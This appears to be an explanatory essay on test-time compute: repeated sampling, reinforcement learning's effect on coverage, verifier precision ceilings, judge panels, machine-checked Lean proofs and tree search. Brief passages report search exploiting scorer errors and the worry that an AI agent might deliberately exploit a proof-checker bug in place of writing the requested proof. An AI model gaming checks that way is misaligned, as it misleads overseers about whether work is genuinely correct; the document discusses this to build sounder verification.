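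Brown and colleagues plotted coverage against the number of attempts on a logarithmic scale. On a given task, the curves for models from the same family were S-shaped with similar slopes, but shifted left or right. A shift on this scale means multiplying the number of attempts, so the weaker model needs roughly a constant multiple of the stronger model's attempts to reach the same coverage.

The coverage formula suggests why. If the weaker model's base success rate is a tenth of the stronger one's on every problem, and both rates are small, ten times as many attempts give it about the same chance of solving each problem. For example, a model with a 1% success rate has a 63.4% chance of solving a problem in 100 attempts, and a model with a 0.1% rate has a 63.2% chance in 1,000. With enough attempts, a weak model can therefore outperform a strong one that answers only once. If the strong model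 searches too, the weak one needs ten attempts for each of the strong one's to match it. If the weak model's success rate on a problem is zero, it won't solve that problem in any number of attempts.

The slopes are similar but not identical. In Schaeffer and colleagues' fits for the Pythia models on MATH, the exponent rises from 0.194 for the smallest model, with 70 million weights, to 0.370 for the largest, with 12 billion. A higher exponent means that failures fall faster with more attempts. On the fitted curves, Pythia-160M needs about 5 attempts to match one by the largest model and about 2,400 to match 100, so the required multiple grows from 5 to 24. Pythia-160M still uses less computation, because the largest model has 75 times as many weights, but this advantage shrinks as both make more attempts. These comparisons assume a perfect check of the answers. Without one, a model may reach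 the right answer and still return a wrong one.

### Does reinforcement learning widen a model's reach?

Making more attempts doesn't change a model's chance of succeeding on each one, but training can raise it. Much of the ability of reasoning models such as o1 comes from reinforcement learning. In the version discussed here, the model makes several attempts at each training problem, a program checks the final answers, and training adjusts the model's weights to make successful attempts more likely. Researchers disagree about whether this lets a model solve problems it couldn't solve before or only makes it more likely to reach answers it could already reach.

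Training can raise a model's accuracy on single attempts while reducing the share of problems it solves in many attempts. Suppose a model's success rate before training is 20% on one problem and 2% on another, and training changes these rates to 60% and zero. Its average accuracy with one attempt rises from 11% to 30%, but its coverage, the expected share of problems it solves at least once in 100 attempts, falls from 93% to 50%.

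Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, models trained with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, but the models they started from overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, one starting model with 32 billion weights was about 9 percentage points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. In a separate training run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while coverage at 256 attempts fell. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) likewise concludes that the current training recipe mostly preserves a model's coverage without expanding it.

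This result is unsurprising because training is itself a search by repeated attempts, and the model learns little from problems that the search doesn't solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a common method scores each attempt against the average of its group. If every attempt in the group fails, none is better than average, and the model learns nothing from the problem. By the coverage formula, a group of eight attempts has a 57% chance of containing a success if the base success rate is 10%, but only a 0.8% chance if it is 0.1%.

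Cai and colleagues tested a remedy on five starting models. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered average coverage at 256 attempts by 0.5 percentage points. They then ran three rounds of training, each starting with a teacher's worked solutions to about 20 problems near the limit of what the model could solve and ending with reinforcement learning. This raised coverage 9.8 points above that of the starting models. Reinforcement learning can't account for the whole gain, because the teacher's solutions added outside information. Yue and colleagues also found that training on a stronger model's solutions increased coverage.

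One objection is that coverage counts lucky guesses. Answers on the AIME, an American mathematics competition that many of these studies use, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses per problem would include the correct answer for about 23% of problems. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore counts an attempt only if its reasoning is also correct, and finds that by that measure reinforcement learning helps at any number of attempts.

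Guessing probably doesn't explain the whole pattern, though. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the models' correct answers to the hardest grade-school problems they solved. The starting model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The starting models also caught up in programming, where passing a full set of tests by luck is nearly impossible. Guessing could still matter on the AIME when two models are only a few points apart.

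Experiments with tool use offer some evidence that reinforcement learning can expand the range of problems a model can solve. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions with a search tool. Some questions need two searches in sequence, such as finding out who directed a film and then looking up the director's nationality. Given 64 attempts at each of 100 such questions, the starting model solved 77 and the trained model solved 81, including five that the starting model missed. The trained model also missed one that the starting model solved. On mathematics problems, which weren't part of the training, both models solved 84 of 100, but each solved three that the other missed. A net gain of four is therefore weak evidence. In addition, a problem that the starting model solves on 1% of attempts has about an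 even chance of going unsolved in 64 attempts, so the starting model may have been able to solve some of the five with more attempts.

The same experiment shows a clearer difference between training methods. Zhai and colleagues trained another copy of the model to imitate expert solutions to the same 200 training problems, and it solved only 73 of the two-step questions. The model trained by reinforcement learning solved nine questions that this copy missed, and missed only one that the copy solved. Imitation therefore doesn't always widen coverage. Its effect may depend on whether the examples come from a strong reasoning model or, as here, from a template based on the dataset's annotations.

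A more recent experiment complicates both positions. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested a model with 4 billion weights on 120 AIME problems. Reinforcement learning raised its single-attempt accuracy from 10.26% to 19.77%, but at 256 attempts accuracy was about the same before training (61.64%) and after (61.40%). Making the original model begin each answer with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, produced about a third of the accuracy gain that reinforcement learning did. This suggests that the model had much of the ability before reinforcement learning.

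Zhang and colleagues then combined the two versions. The starting model wrote the text, but at the about 4% of positions where the two versions preferred different next tokens, they used the trained model's choice. With one attempt per problem, the combination solved 18.98%, nearly matching the trained model. With 256 attempts, it solved 67.50%, which is clearly better than the trained model, but its lead over the starting model could be chance. The combination also runs both models at every step, so each attempt takes more computation than with either model alone.

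One possible explanation is that reinforcement learning teaches useful choices but also makes a model's attempts too alike. In 16 attempts at a problem, the starting model produced an average of 15.6 different openings, the trained model 3.2, and the combination 9.7. Zhang and colleagues say they haven't shown that the loss of variety causes the difference in coverage, or that the combination reaches anything the starting model never could.

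Overall, the evidence suggests that ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics mostly raises the probability of answers the model could already reach. However, this evidence comes from models with at most 32 billion weights, and leading developers train much larger ones. Cai and colleagues also cite work in which longer, carefully controlled training did widen coverage. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, calls the debate unresolved and suggests that the result depends on how close the model is to solving the task before training.

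When the number of attempts is limited, it may not matter much whether training makes new answers reachable or only makes reachable ones more likely. Training that raises the success rate per attempt from 0.01% to 1% raises the chance of solving the problem within 100 attempts from 1% to 63%, even though the answer was technically reachable before. Training also changes how much repeated attempts help. In Zhang and colleagues' test, going from one attempt to 256 added 51 percentage points for the starting model and 42 for the trained one, because reinforcement learning had already provided part of the gain that repeated attempts would otherwise give.

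## Choosing among attempts with an imperfect check

A correct attempt helps only if the system can recognise and submit it. On MATH, extra attempts raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage from 82.9% to 98.44%, but raised its accuracy by less than one percentage point with every selection method Brown and colleagues used.

Brown and colleagues tried taking a majority vote, picking the answer that a trained scorer rated highest, and taking a vote weighted by the scores. All three levelled off at around 100 attempts.

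### The precision ceiling

A common design is to draw attempts until a verifier accepts one, then submit it. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) derives an exact formula for how often the submitted attempt is correct on a given problem. The inputs are the base success rate p, the chance t that the verifier accepts a correct attempt (the true-accept rate), and the chance f that it accepts a wrong one (the false-accept rate).

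An attempt is correct and passes with probability tp. It is wrong and passes anyway with probability f(1 − p). The chance that it passes at all is therefore s = tp + f(1 − p). The system submits the nth attempt, and is right, if the verifier rejects the n − 1 attempts before it and the nth is correct and passes. That has probability (1 − s)^(n − 1) × tp. Adding this up over N attempts gives:

Accuracy after N attempts = (tp / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

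As N grows, (1 − s)^N shrinks to zero and leaves the precision ceiling:

Precision ceiling = tp / (tp + f(1 − p))

Suppose the verifier accepts 90% of correct attempts and 10% of wrong ones, and 10% of a weak model's attempts are correct. In 100 attempts, the model produces about 10 correct answers, of which 9 pass, and 90 wrong answers, of which 9 also pass. Half of the answers that pass are wrong, so accuracy cannot exceed 50%, however many attempts the model makes. It reaches 31% after 5 attempts and 49% after 20.

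A model with a base success rate of 50% matches that ceiling with one unchecked attempt. In every 100 attempts, the same verifier passes about 45 of this model's correct answers and 5 of its wrong ones, so its ceiling is 90%. It reaches 87% after five attempts.

The formula is simpler in terms of odds. Passing the check multiplies the odds that an attempt is correct by t/f, which is 9 here. The weak model's odds go from 1:9 to 1:1, and the stronger model's from 1:1 to 9:1. Drawing more attempts doesn't improve these odds, because each attempt that passes has still passed only one check. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) reaches an equivalent result by instead treating selection as the problem of turning the model's distribution of answers into a better one.

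The table shows the ceiling for a verifier that accepts 90% of correct attempts.

| Base success rate | f = 10% | f = 1% | f = 0.1% | f = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 99% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 10% | 50% | 91% | 99% | 100% |
| 1% | 8% | 48% | 90% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 8% | 47% | 100% |

A verifier is useful only if its false-accept rate is well below the base success rate. This is hard to achieve in large searches, because most problems still unsolved after 1,000 attempts have base success rates of around 0.1% or less. If a verifier wrongly accepts 1% of attempts on those problems, most of the answers it accepts would be wrong.

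False accepts do less harm in small searches. Iyengar proves that with N attempts, false accepts reduce accuracy by at most N times the average false-accept rate. With ten attempts and an average rate of 0.1%, the loss is at most one percentage point.

Rejecting correct answers does less harm than accepting wrong ones. If f is zero, the ceiling is 100% whatever t is, and a low t only makes the search longer. Correct answers are often rejected in practice. When Brown and colleagues ran CodeContests test suites on solutions that the dataset lists as correct, some solutions failed for 35 of the 122 problems. Tests whose results vary between runs can be worse, because a wrong program may pass by chance. Brown and colleagues found such tests for 11.3% of the issues in SWE-bench Lite.

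Rejecting a correct answer lowers the success rate when there is no other attempt to submit. Iyengar studied an agent that fixes software issues, with a language model judging its fixes. When the agent made only one attempt, submitting it unchecked resolved 32.5% of issues, while submitting it only if the judge gave it at least a 50% chance of being right resolved 25.1%. The best policy used no check for one attempt, a lenient check for two, and a stricter check for four or more.

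### Weak models that can't catch up

Short programming tasks show the ceiling in practice. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) uses two sets of such tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. It uses their limited original tests as the verifier, and counts a program as correct only if it also passes the many tests that other researchers had added. One task is to write a function that returns the positive numbers in a list. A small model's program also turned decimals into whole numbers, but it passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

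A model's accuracy with unlimited attempts is the share of its passing programs that are really correct. For many of the weaker models, the measured share was below GPT-4o's accuracy with a single attempt, so no inference budget would let them catch up using these tests.

The best number of attempts also depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Stroebl and colleagues describe a simple model, based on the results of Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, in which 58% of tasks are easy and the rest are hard. Each attempt succeeds 87% of the time on an easy task and 13% of the time on a hard one. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. A program that passes is therefore correct 96% of the time on an easy task but only 37% of the time on a hard one.

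The model usually solves easy tasks at once, so one rejection raises the probability that the task is hard from 42% to 83%. If a correct submission earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, a second attempt is worth making but a third isn't, even if we ignore the computation it uses. If a wrong submission loses 2 points, only the first attempt is worth making, and if it loses more than about 5, no attempt is. In tests on programs written by four Llama and Code Llama models, the best number of attempts was five or fewer when a wrong submission lost four times as much as a correct one earned.

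Free attempts can do harm here because the system has to submit whatever passes and can't ignore the result.

### Two meanings of "false-positive rate"

Stroebl and colleagues report that weaker models produce false positives at higher rates. Iyengar reports that the false-positive rate on HumanEval rises with a model's ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a small older model, to 31% for GPT-4o. Iyengar presents this as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues' result. Both results can be true because the two rates count the same wrong answers but use different denominators.

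Stroebl and colleagues' comparison of models uses the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Iyengar uses the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts, which is the false-accept rate f in the formula. For example, suppose a weak and a strong model each make 1,000 attempts, and the tests accept every correct program:

| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct attempts | 100 | 900 |
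| Wrong attempts | 900 | 100 |
| Wrong attempts that pass | 18 | 30 |
| Share of wrong attempts that pass | 2% | 30% |
| Share of passing attempts that are wrong | 15% | 3% |

The strong model's wrong programs are much more likely to pass the tests. This is plausibly because they fail only on unusual inputs that the tests don't cover, while a weak model's wrong programs often fail in obvious ways. But the strong model makes so few mistakes that a passing program from it is still more likely to be correct than one from the weak model.

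The earlier example therefore leaves out an effect that favors weak models, because it used the same false-accept rate for both models. If the weak model's rate were 1.5% and the stronger model's were 30%, the weak model would have the higher ceiling, 87% compared with 75%. On HumanEval and MBPP, the stronger models' higher base success rates outweighed this effect, but the formula doesn't guarantee that they always will.

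If a verifier gives scores, a developer can correct for this by adjusting the passing score for each model. Iyengar compared wrong answers to mathematics problems from Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. With a fixed passing score, 16 of 19 trained scorers accepted the larger model's wrong answers more often. After Iyengar reset the passing score for each model so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 did, about as many as chance would produce. A fixed set of tests has no passing score to adjust. With either kind of verifier, a false-accept rate measured on one model's answers may be far below the rate for a stronger model's answers.

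### Voting and its ceiling

A majority vote needs no separate verifier, but its accuracy is also limited. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that as the number of attempts grows, the vote settles on the answer the model gives most often. This happens because each answer's share of the votes approaches the probability that the model gives it. The accuracy of voting therefore approaches the share of problems on which the model's most common answer is correct.

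Voting among a model's attempts works when its mistakes differ from one another. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a problem 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. A single attempt is right 30% of the time, but a vote among thousands of attempts is almost always wrong, even though the correct answer appears hundreds of times. If the wrong attempts were instead spread over many answers, none given more than 10% of the time, the vote would almost always be right.

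Bay and Yearick measured this by having a Llama model with 1 billion weights attempt each of 500 MATH problems 256 times. A single attempt was right about 27% of the time. At least one attempt was right on 88% of the problems, but the accuracy of voting levelled off at 45% after about 64 attempts. The model gave the correct answer more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, so more than half of the vote's successes came from problems where the correct answer was the most common one but not a majority.

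Bay and Yearick also checked whether the attempts influence one another by comparing five separate runs. A problem's success rate barely changed between runs, which supports treating attempts at the same problem as independent. Voting stops improving because more independent attempts only make it clearer which answer the model gives most often.

Choosing the highest-scoring attempt avoids this limit but depends on how accurately the scorer judges the few answers it rates highest. Iyengar shows that as attempts increase, accuracy approaches the share of answers at the very top of the score range that are correct. The same scoring method can work well on one set of problems and badly on another. A score that combines many weak verifiers picked the right answer 86% to 93% of the time on MATH problems, compared with about 81% for language-model judges. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science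 questions, it picked the right answer only about 43% of the time, compared with 46% to 49% for a single judge.

Most of the gain from picking the top-scoring answer comes from the early attempts. In *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, Sarkar and Baichoo (2026) examined 185 sets of scored answers. The median accuracy curve came within about three percentage points of its best value by the tenth attempt.

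### When more judges help

Unlike more attempts, more checks of each attempt can raise the precision ceiling. Suppose one verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. A majority vote of three such verifiers accepts 97.2% of correct answers and 2.8% of wrong ones if their mistakes are independent. This raises the weak model's ceiling from 50% to 79%, and five verifiers would raise it to 93%. If the verifiers all make the same mistakes, the ceiling stays at 50% however many there are.

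Real judges' errors are partly correlated. Bay and Yearick cite a study of nine judge models whose errors had an average correlation of about 0.39. They use a formula from survey research, in which n opinions with average correlation ρ carry as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. The nine judges are therefore equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent judges. Even an unlimited number of judges with the same average correlation would be equivalent to only 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

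Adding judges can even lower the ceiling, because a majority vote reinforces the judges' most common verdicts, including their shared mistakes. Iyengar proves that this happens exactly when the extra judges raise the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of correct ones.

In one of Iyengar's examples, a model has a base success rate of 40%. All judges accept the same 90% of the correct answers and reject the other 10%, so voting doesn't change which correct answers are accepted. Among the wrong answers, 60% are convincing, and each of these has a 75% chance of fooling any given judge. For the other 40%, the chance is 5%. A single judge therefore accepts 47% of the wrong answers. A large panel accepts nearly all the convincing ones and almost none of the others, or about 60% of all wrong answers. The ceiling therefore falls from 56% with one judge to 50% with the panel.

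Iyengar tested the condition using recorded verdicts from eight language-model judges on answers from a Llama model with 70 billion weights. Each check used a judge picked at random. On MATH problems, about a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six judges. Going from one check to nine raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%. The ceiling fell on 61% of the problems, but the average hardly changed, and final accuracy changed by at most 0.3 percentage points. Using nine checks therefore did little harm, but it took nine times as much computation as using one, for no benefit.

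On GPQA, nine checks cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and slightly raised the acceptance of correct ones. The ceiling rose on 86% of the questions. Final accuracy improved by 1.2 percentage points with 4 attempts per question and by 4.8 with 64. A developer would need to test a panel on problems with known answers to find out which case applies.

Using several models to generate the attempts has a similar limitation, since different models often fail on the same problems. On MATH, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B each had a success rate below 5% on 38 of 128 problems. If their failures were independent, mixing the two should have added about 5 percentage points to coverage, but it added 1.6.

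### Spending compute on verification

The precision ceiling assumes the verifier's accuracy is fixed. But a language model verifier can reason for longer, check an answer several times or compare it with other answers, and each of these might change t and f.

*Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi, 2025) found that choosing among attempts with an imperfect check can work well. A model generated many answers at random and then checked them itself. Performance kept improving as the computation for both steps increased, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, an ordinary language model from 2024, overtook o1-preview, an early reasoning model, on popular reasoning benchmarks.

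*Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* used a much more thorough check than asking whether an answer is right. One of its prompts instructs the model to quote each sentence of a solution before assessing it. The prompt also suggests redoing complicated algebra in small steps and comparing a sentence with the matching one in another solution.

Zhao and colleagues found that comparing answers helps a model locate errors. If two solutions agree up to the fourth line and then diverge, at least one of them probably goes wrong near that point, so the verifier can concentrate there. They also found that verification became more accurate as the pool of answers grew. Extra attempts can therefore make checking more accurate, an effect the ceiling formula leaves out because it treats each attempt as checked separately.

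This doesn't necessarily conflict with the plateau that Brown and colleagues found, because their scorer rated each solution on its own and their votes ignored the reasoning. They also found signs that a better verifier would have had soundly reasoned solutions to choose from. They read 105 solutions by Llama-3-8B-Instruct that reached the listed answer to grade-school problems, and over 90% used sound reasoning, including most of those for problems the model rarely solved.

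Zhao and colleagues show that self-checking can help, but not that it will on every task. They also report that leading models were remarkably poor at verification without this kind of help. More checking can also repeat a mistake the checkers share, as happened with the judges on MATH. Step-by-step comparison seems most likely to help when a solution contains a specific faulty step that the model can recognise once it looks there.

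### Machine-checked proofs

Mathematics has a verifier with a false-accept rate of practically zero. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, usually by a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is a language for writing such proofs, and its kernel, a small program, checks every step.

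If a checker is sound, meaning it never accepts a wrong answer, we can trust any answer that passes, however rarely the model succeeds. Suppose a model writes a correct proof once in a million attempts. A million attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one correct proof, and the checker will reject all the wrong ones. Large searches can therefore be useful in formal mathematics even when each attempt is very unlikely to succeed. But if the checker accepted one in every thousand wrong proofs, about 99.9% of the proofs that passed would be wrong.

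In November 2026, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, far more than a person could check by reading. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. (Mathlib is the main library of mathematics written in Lean.)

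The statement gives four reasons. Experts had already vetted Mathlib's wording of the hypothesis. Dozens of people had compiled Alpöge's code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly the one in Mathlib. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records many of these checks as they ran. The code has 175,187 modules, and the main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms. One independent checker checked the whole exported proof in under 28 minutes. Nobody had to judge whether the argument was plausible, and the number of earlier failed attempts didn't matter.

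Even so, a proof checker is software and can have bugs. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), written by Lean's creator, reports that AI agents are very effective at finding such bugs, including in the kernel. A search that tries enough proofs might therefore find one that passes only because of a bug. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes the worry that an AI agent might deliberately exploit a bug instead of writing the proof it was asked for, though Breitner hasn't seen an agent do this without being told to.

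Breitner responded with a checker called con-leche, which comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem if standard set theory is consistent. Claude wrote the checker and its proof under Breitner's supervision. Because con-leche could still fail if the software that compiles or runs it has a bug, Breitner also produced a version in another programming language, Rust. De Moura thinks the same bug is very unlikely to affect both versions. Panels of language-model judges often lack this independence. Both versions of con-leche accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

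A sound checker guarantees only the statement it is given. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a Lean blog, warns that readers need to run several tests before relying on AI-generated code of this kind. theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes the post's finding that, for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI hadn't said that the code did. One paper claims to prove an algebra conjecture open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only one of the paper's corollaries.

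Brown and colleagues suggest extending this kind of verification by translating informal problems into Lean. Someone then has to judge whether the translation means the same as the original, and they can be wrong. This is usually much easier than judging the whole solution, because a theorem's statement can be a few lines long even when its proof runs to millions. Experts had already done this work for the Riemann hypothesis before the proof existed. It is unclear what formal statement a program could check for tasks such as giving medical advice or assessing a policy report.

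## Longer reasoning and tree search

When a model makes independent attempts at a problem, an attempt that gets nine out of ten steps right still fails, and the next one starts from scratch. With a way to judge partial solutions, a search can keep the good ones and drop the rest.

Searching step by step can solve far more problems than sampling complete solutions, with about the same amount of writing. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, a model gets each step right 80% of the time, and one wrong step ruins the solution. A single attempt succeeds with probability 0.8^10, or about 11%. If the model makes four complete attempts and a perfect check picks out any correct one, it succeeds 37% of the time. If it instead drafts four versions of each step and continues from a correct one, at least one of the four is correct 99.8% of the time, so the model solves the whole problem 98% of the time.

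This only works if the scorer can identify the correct version of a step. If it keeps a correct step 95% of the time, the success rate falls to 60%. At 90%, the success rate falls to 35%, slightly worse than with four complete attempts. A scorer that picks at random brings it back to 11%, so the extra writing doesn't help. If the scorer tends to select plausible mistakes and keeps a correct step only 70% of the time, the success rate is 3%.

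### How tree search works in Go

In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Eric Jang*, the AI researcher explains how to rebuild AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. A Go board has 361 points and a game can last 300 moves, which allows about 361^300 sequences of moves. No computer can examine them all, so the program builds a small tree of possible continuations from the current position. For each position, a neural network estimates which moves are promising and how likely the player is to win.

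The program grows the tree in rounds called simulations. It begins each one by selecting a path through the existing tree. At every position on the way, it takes the move with the highest score:

Score of move a = Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a))

Q(a) is the average result of the simulations that tried the move, and P(a) is the probability the network initially gave it. N is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, N(a) is the number that tried this move, and c controls how much the program explores.

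Suppose c is 1 and the program has run 100 simulations. Move A has a P of 0.7, and 90 simulations tried it with an average result of 0.55. Move B has a P of 0.3, and 10 simulations tried it with an average result of 0.45. A scores 0.55 + 0.7 × 10/91, or 0.63, and B scores 0.45 + 0.3 × 10/11, or 0.72. The program tries B next, although A has the higher average so far, because fewer simulations have tried B.

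When the path reaches a position at the edge of the tree, the program expands the tree by adding the possible next moves. It evaluates the new positions with the network's estimate of who will win, so it doesn't have to play the game to the end. It then backs up the result by updating the average for every move on the path. For example, if a move averaged 0.50 over four simulations and the new result is 0.90, its average becomes 0.58. A position that is good for one player is equally bad for the other, so the program flips the estimate at each turn.

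After a few hundred or a few thousand simulations, the program plays the move it has tried most often. Jang believes AlphaGo used tens of thousands per move in its match against the Go champion Lee Sedol.

### Why the evaluator matters

Suppose the network rates a losing move at 0.8 and a winning one at 0.6, and makes the same mistake about the positions that follow. If both moves have a P of 0.5 and c is 1, about 82 of the first 100 simulations go to the losing move, and the program plays it. Further simulations give the losing move an even larger share. The search can correct the mistake only if it goes deep enough to reach the end of the game or positions that the network judges correctly.

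A program with a perfect evaluator would not need to search beyond the next move. It could rate the position after each legal move and play the move with the best rating. Looking further ahead would never change its choice, so in the theory's terms any further computation would have a value of zero.

Modern Go programs need much less search during play than AlphaGo did, because their networks have been trained to predict what a search would find. Jang told the Dwarkesh Podcast that a network with under 3 million weights, playing its first guess without search, would most likely beat most human players. Search helps most when the network is good enough to suggest promising moves but still wrong often enough that looking ahead can change the decision.

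### Why text is harder to search

Developers can train a Go evaluator on the results of finished games, but a half-written policy report has no such result to predict. Even in mathematics, where the final answer may be easy to check, tree search still requires a way to judge how promising an unfinished solution is.

The selection formula also uses counts of how often the search has tried each move. A Go position has at most 361 moves, and a search can try the best ones hundreds of times. A language model writing the next step of an argument will almost never write the same step twice, so nearly every count is zero or one, and the counts do little to distinguish the steps. The search could treat each token as a move instead, but a single token rarely makes much difference. Jang suspects that the formula would then favour obvious thoughts that are correct but don't help solve the problem.

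He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that "the jury is still out" on the method for language models. He thinks it suits mathematics better than business negotiation, because in mathematics one can often back up and see which paths look good. Reasoning models do something similar without an explicit tree when they abandon one approach in the middle of a text and try another.

### Matching the search to the problem

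In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested which kind of search works best on which problems. They used PaLM 2-S*, a Google language model, and 500 problems from MATH. To measure difficulty, they had the model attempt each problem 2,048 times and sorted the problems into five equal groups by its success rate. These groups predicted the benefit of extra compute better than MATH's own difficulty labels did. This fits the theory that the value of another attempt depends on the model's base success rate.

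For tree search they needed a scorer for unfinished solutions. They had the model complete solutions many times from a given step and trained the scorer to predict how often the continuations would reach the right answer, much like the estimate of winning in Go. An earlier version, trained on people's ratings of GPT-4's solutions, gave high scores to wrong solutions by PaLM 2, probably because the two models write differently.

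Snell and colleagues then compared two ways of using the scorer. In best-of-N, the model writes N complete solutions and the scorer rates each one. The system adds up the ratings of solutions that share a final answer and submits the answer with the highest total. In beam search, the scorer rates the partial solutions after every step. With a budget of 256, for example, the model writes 256 first steps, the system keeps the 64 with the highest scores, the model writes four continuations of each, and the process repeats.

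Averaged over all problems, beam search was clearly better than best-of-N with small budgets, but its lead shrank as the budget grew, and with large budgets it often did worse. On the two easiest groups of problems, beam search became less accurate as its budget increased. On the third and fourth groups, which were harder, it consistently beat best-of-N. On the hardest group, no method made much progress.

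Snell and colleagues think the decline on easy problems happens because the search exploits errors in the scorer. The model's solutions to these problems are often already right, so a stronger search mostly finds text that the scorer overrates. Some of the solutions it found ended in repetitive steps that added nothing, and others were only one or two steps long. On harder problems, the model seldom reaches the answer unaided, so the scorer's guidance during the search helps more than its errors hurt.

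Lookahead search, a more elaborate method, generally did worse than the simpler methods when all used the same amount of computation. Before scoring a step, it writes up to three more, which should make the score more accurate but takes up to four times as much computation per solution. Snell and colleagues consider it representative of how the Go method would work on text with a scorer that is already trained. So for this model and scorer, using computation to generate more solutions worked better than using it to improve the estimate of each step.

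### Revising an answer

A model can also revise a complete answer. Asking 2024 models to correct their own reasoning mostly didn't help, so Snell and colleagues trained PaLM 2-S* to do it. Each training example contained up to four wrong answers followed by a correct one. They chose wrong answers that resembled the correct one so that the model would learn to repair mistakes instead of starting again.

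The trained model's accuracy rose gradually over a chain of revisions, even beyond the four it had trained on. But it turned about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones at the next revision. Its training examples had never included a correct answer that it should leave unchanged.

Whether another revision helps depends on how often the model fixes wrong answers and how often it spoils correct ones. Suppose it fixes 20% of its wrong answers and spoils 38% of its correct ones. If it starts at 50% accuracy, one revision gains 10 percentage points and loses 19, leaving it at 41%. If it starts at 10%, one revision raises its accuracy to about 24%. With repeated revision at these rates, accuracy approaches 0.20/(0.20 + 0.38), or about 34%, from either starting point, so revising helps on problems where the model starts below that level and hurts where it starts above.

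Snell and colleagues avoided most of this damage by using a vote or a scorer to choose among all the answers in the chain, instead of submitting the last one. Revising then did slightly better than making the same number of independent attempts.

The best mixture again depended on difficulty. With a budget of 128 answers, the model did best on easy problems when it used them all in one chain of revisions, and on harder problems when it divided them among several separate chains. This is plausibly because a first answer to an easy problem usually needs only a small correction, while a hard problem may need a different approach.

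Choosing the method to suit each problem's difficulty made the search up to four times as efficient. With revisions, 64 answers did better than 256 independent attempts, and with the step scorer, 16 answers nearly matched 64 independent attempts. The adaptive system worked about as well when it estimated difficulty from the scorer's ratings instead of the answer key, but it lost part of its advantage at large search budgets.

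These figures leave out the computation needed to estimate difficulty. Snell and colleagues used 2,048 attempts per problem to estimate it, eight times their largest search budget. To achieve the fourfold saving, a developer would need to estimate difficulty with much less computation.

### How training makes long reasoning useful

A long chain of reasoning contains many small revisions, so the same arithmetic applies. Suppose each revision corrects 20% of the model's wrong answers. If training reduced the share of correct answers that each revision makes wrong from 38% to 2%, a long chain would settle at 91% accuracy instead of 34%.

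Reinforcement learning can teach a model to check its results and abandon failed approaches, because the successful attempts it reinforces can include these steps. Earlier models learned mainly from finished text, from which writers had usually removed their mistakes, so the models had little practice at finding their own.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, had several models reason to set lengths on MATH problems. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which its developers hadn't trained for long reasoning, barely improved with longer reasoning and gained more from a vote among separate attempts. QwQ-32B, which was trained with reinforcement learning, gained much more from longer reasoning.

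So did s1.1-32B, which was trained to imitate written-out reasoning. It reached 83.3% accuracy with about 2,500 tokens of reasoning per problem, while a vote among its attempts needed about nine times as many tokens. Reinforcement learning is therefore not the only way to make long reasoning useful. The comparison can't separate the effects of training and size, since the Llama model has a quarter as many weights as the other two.

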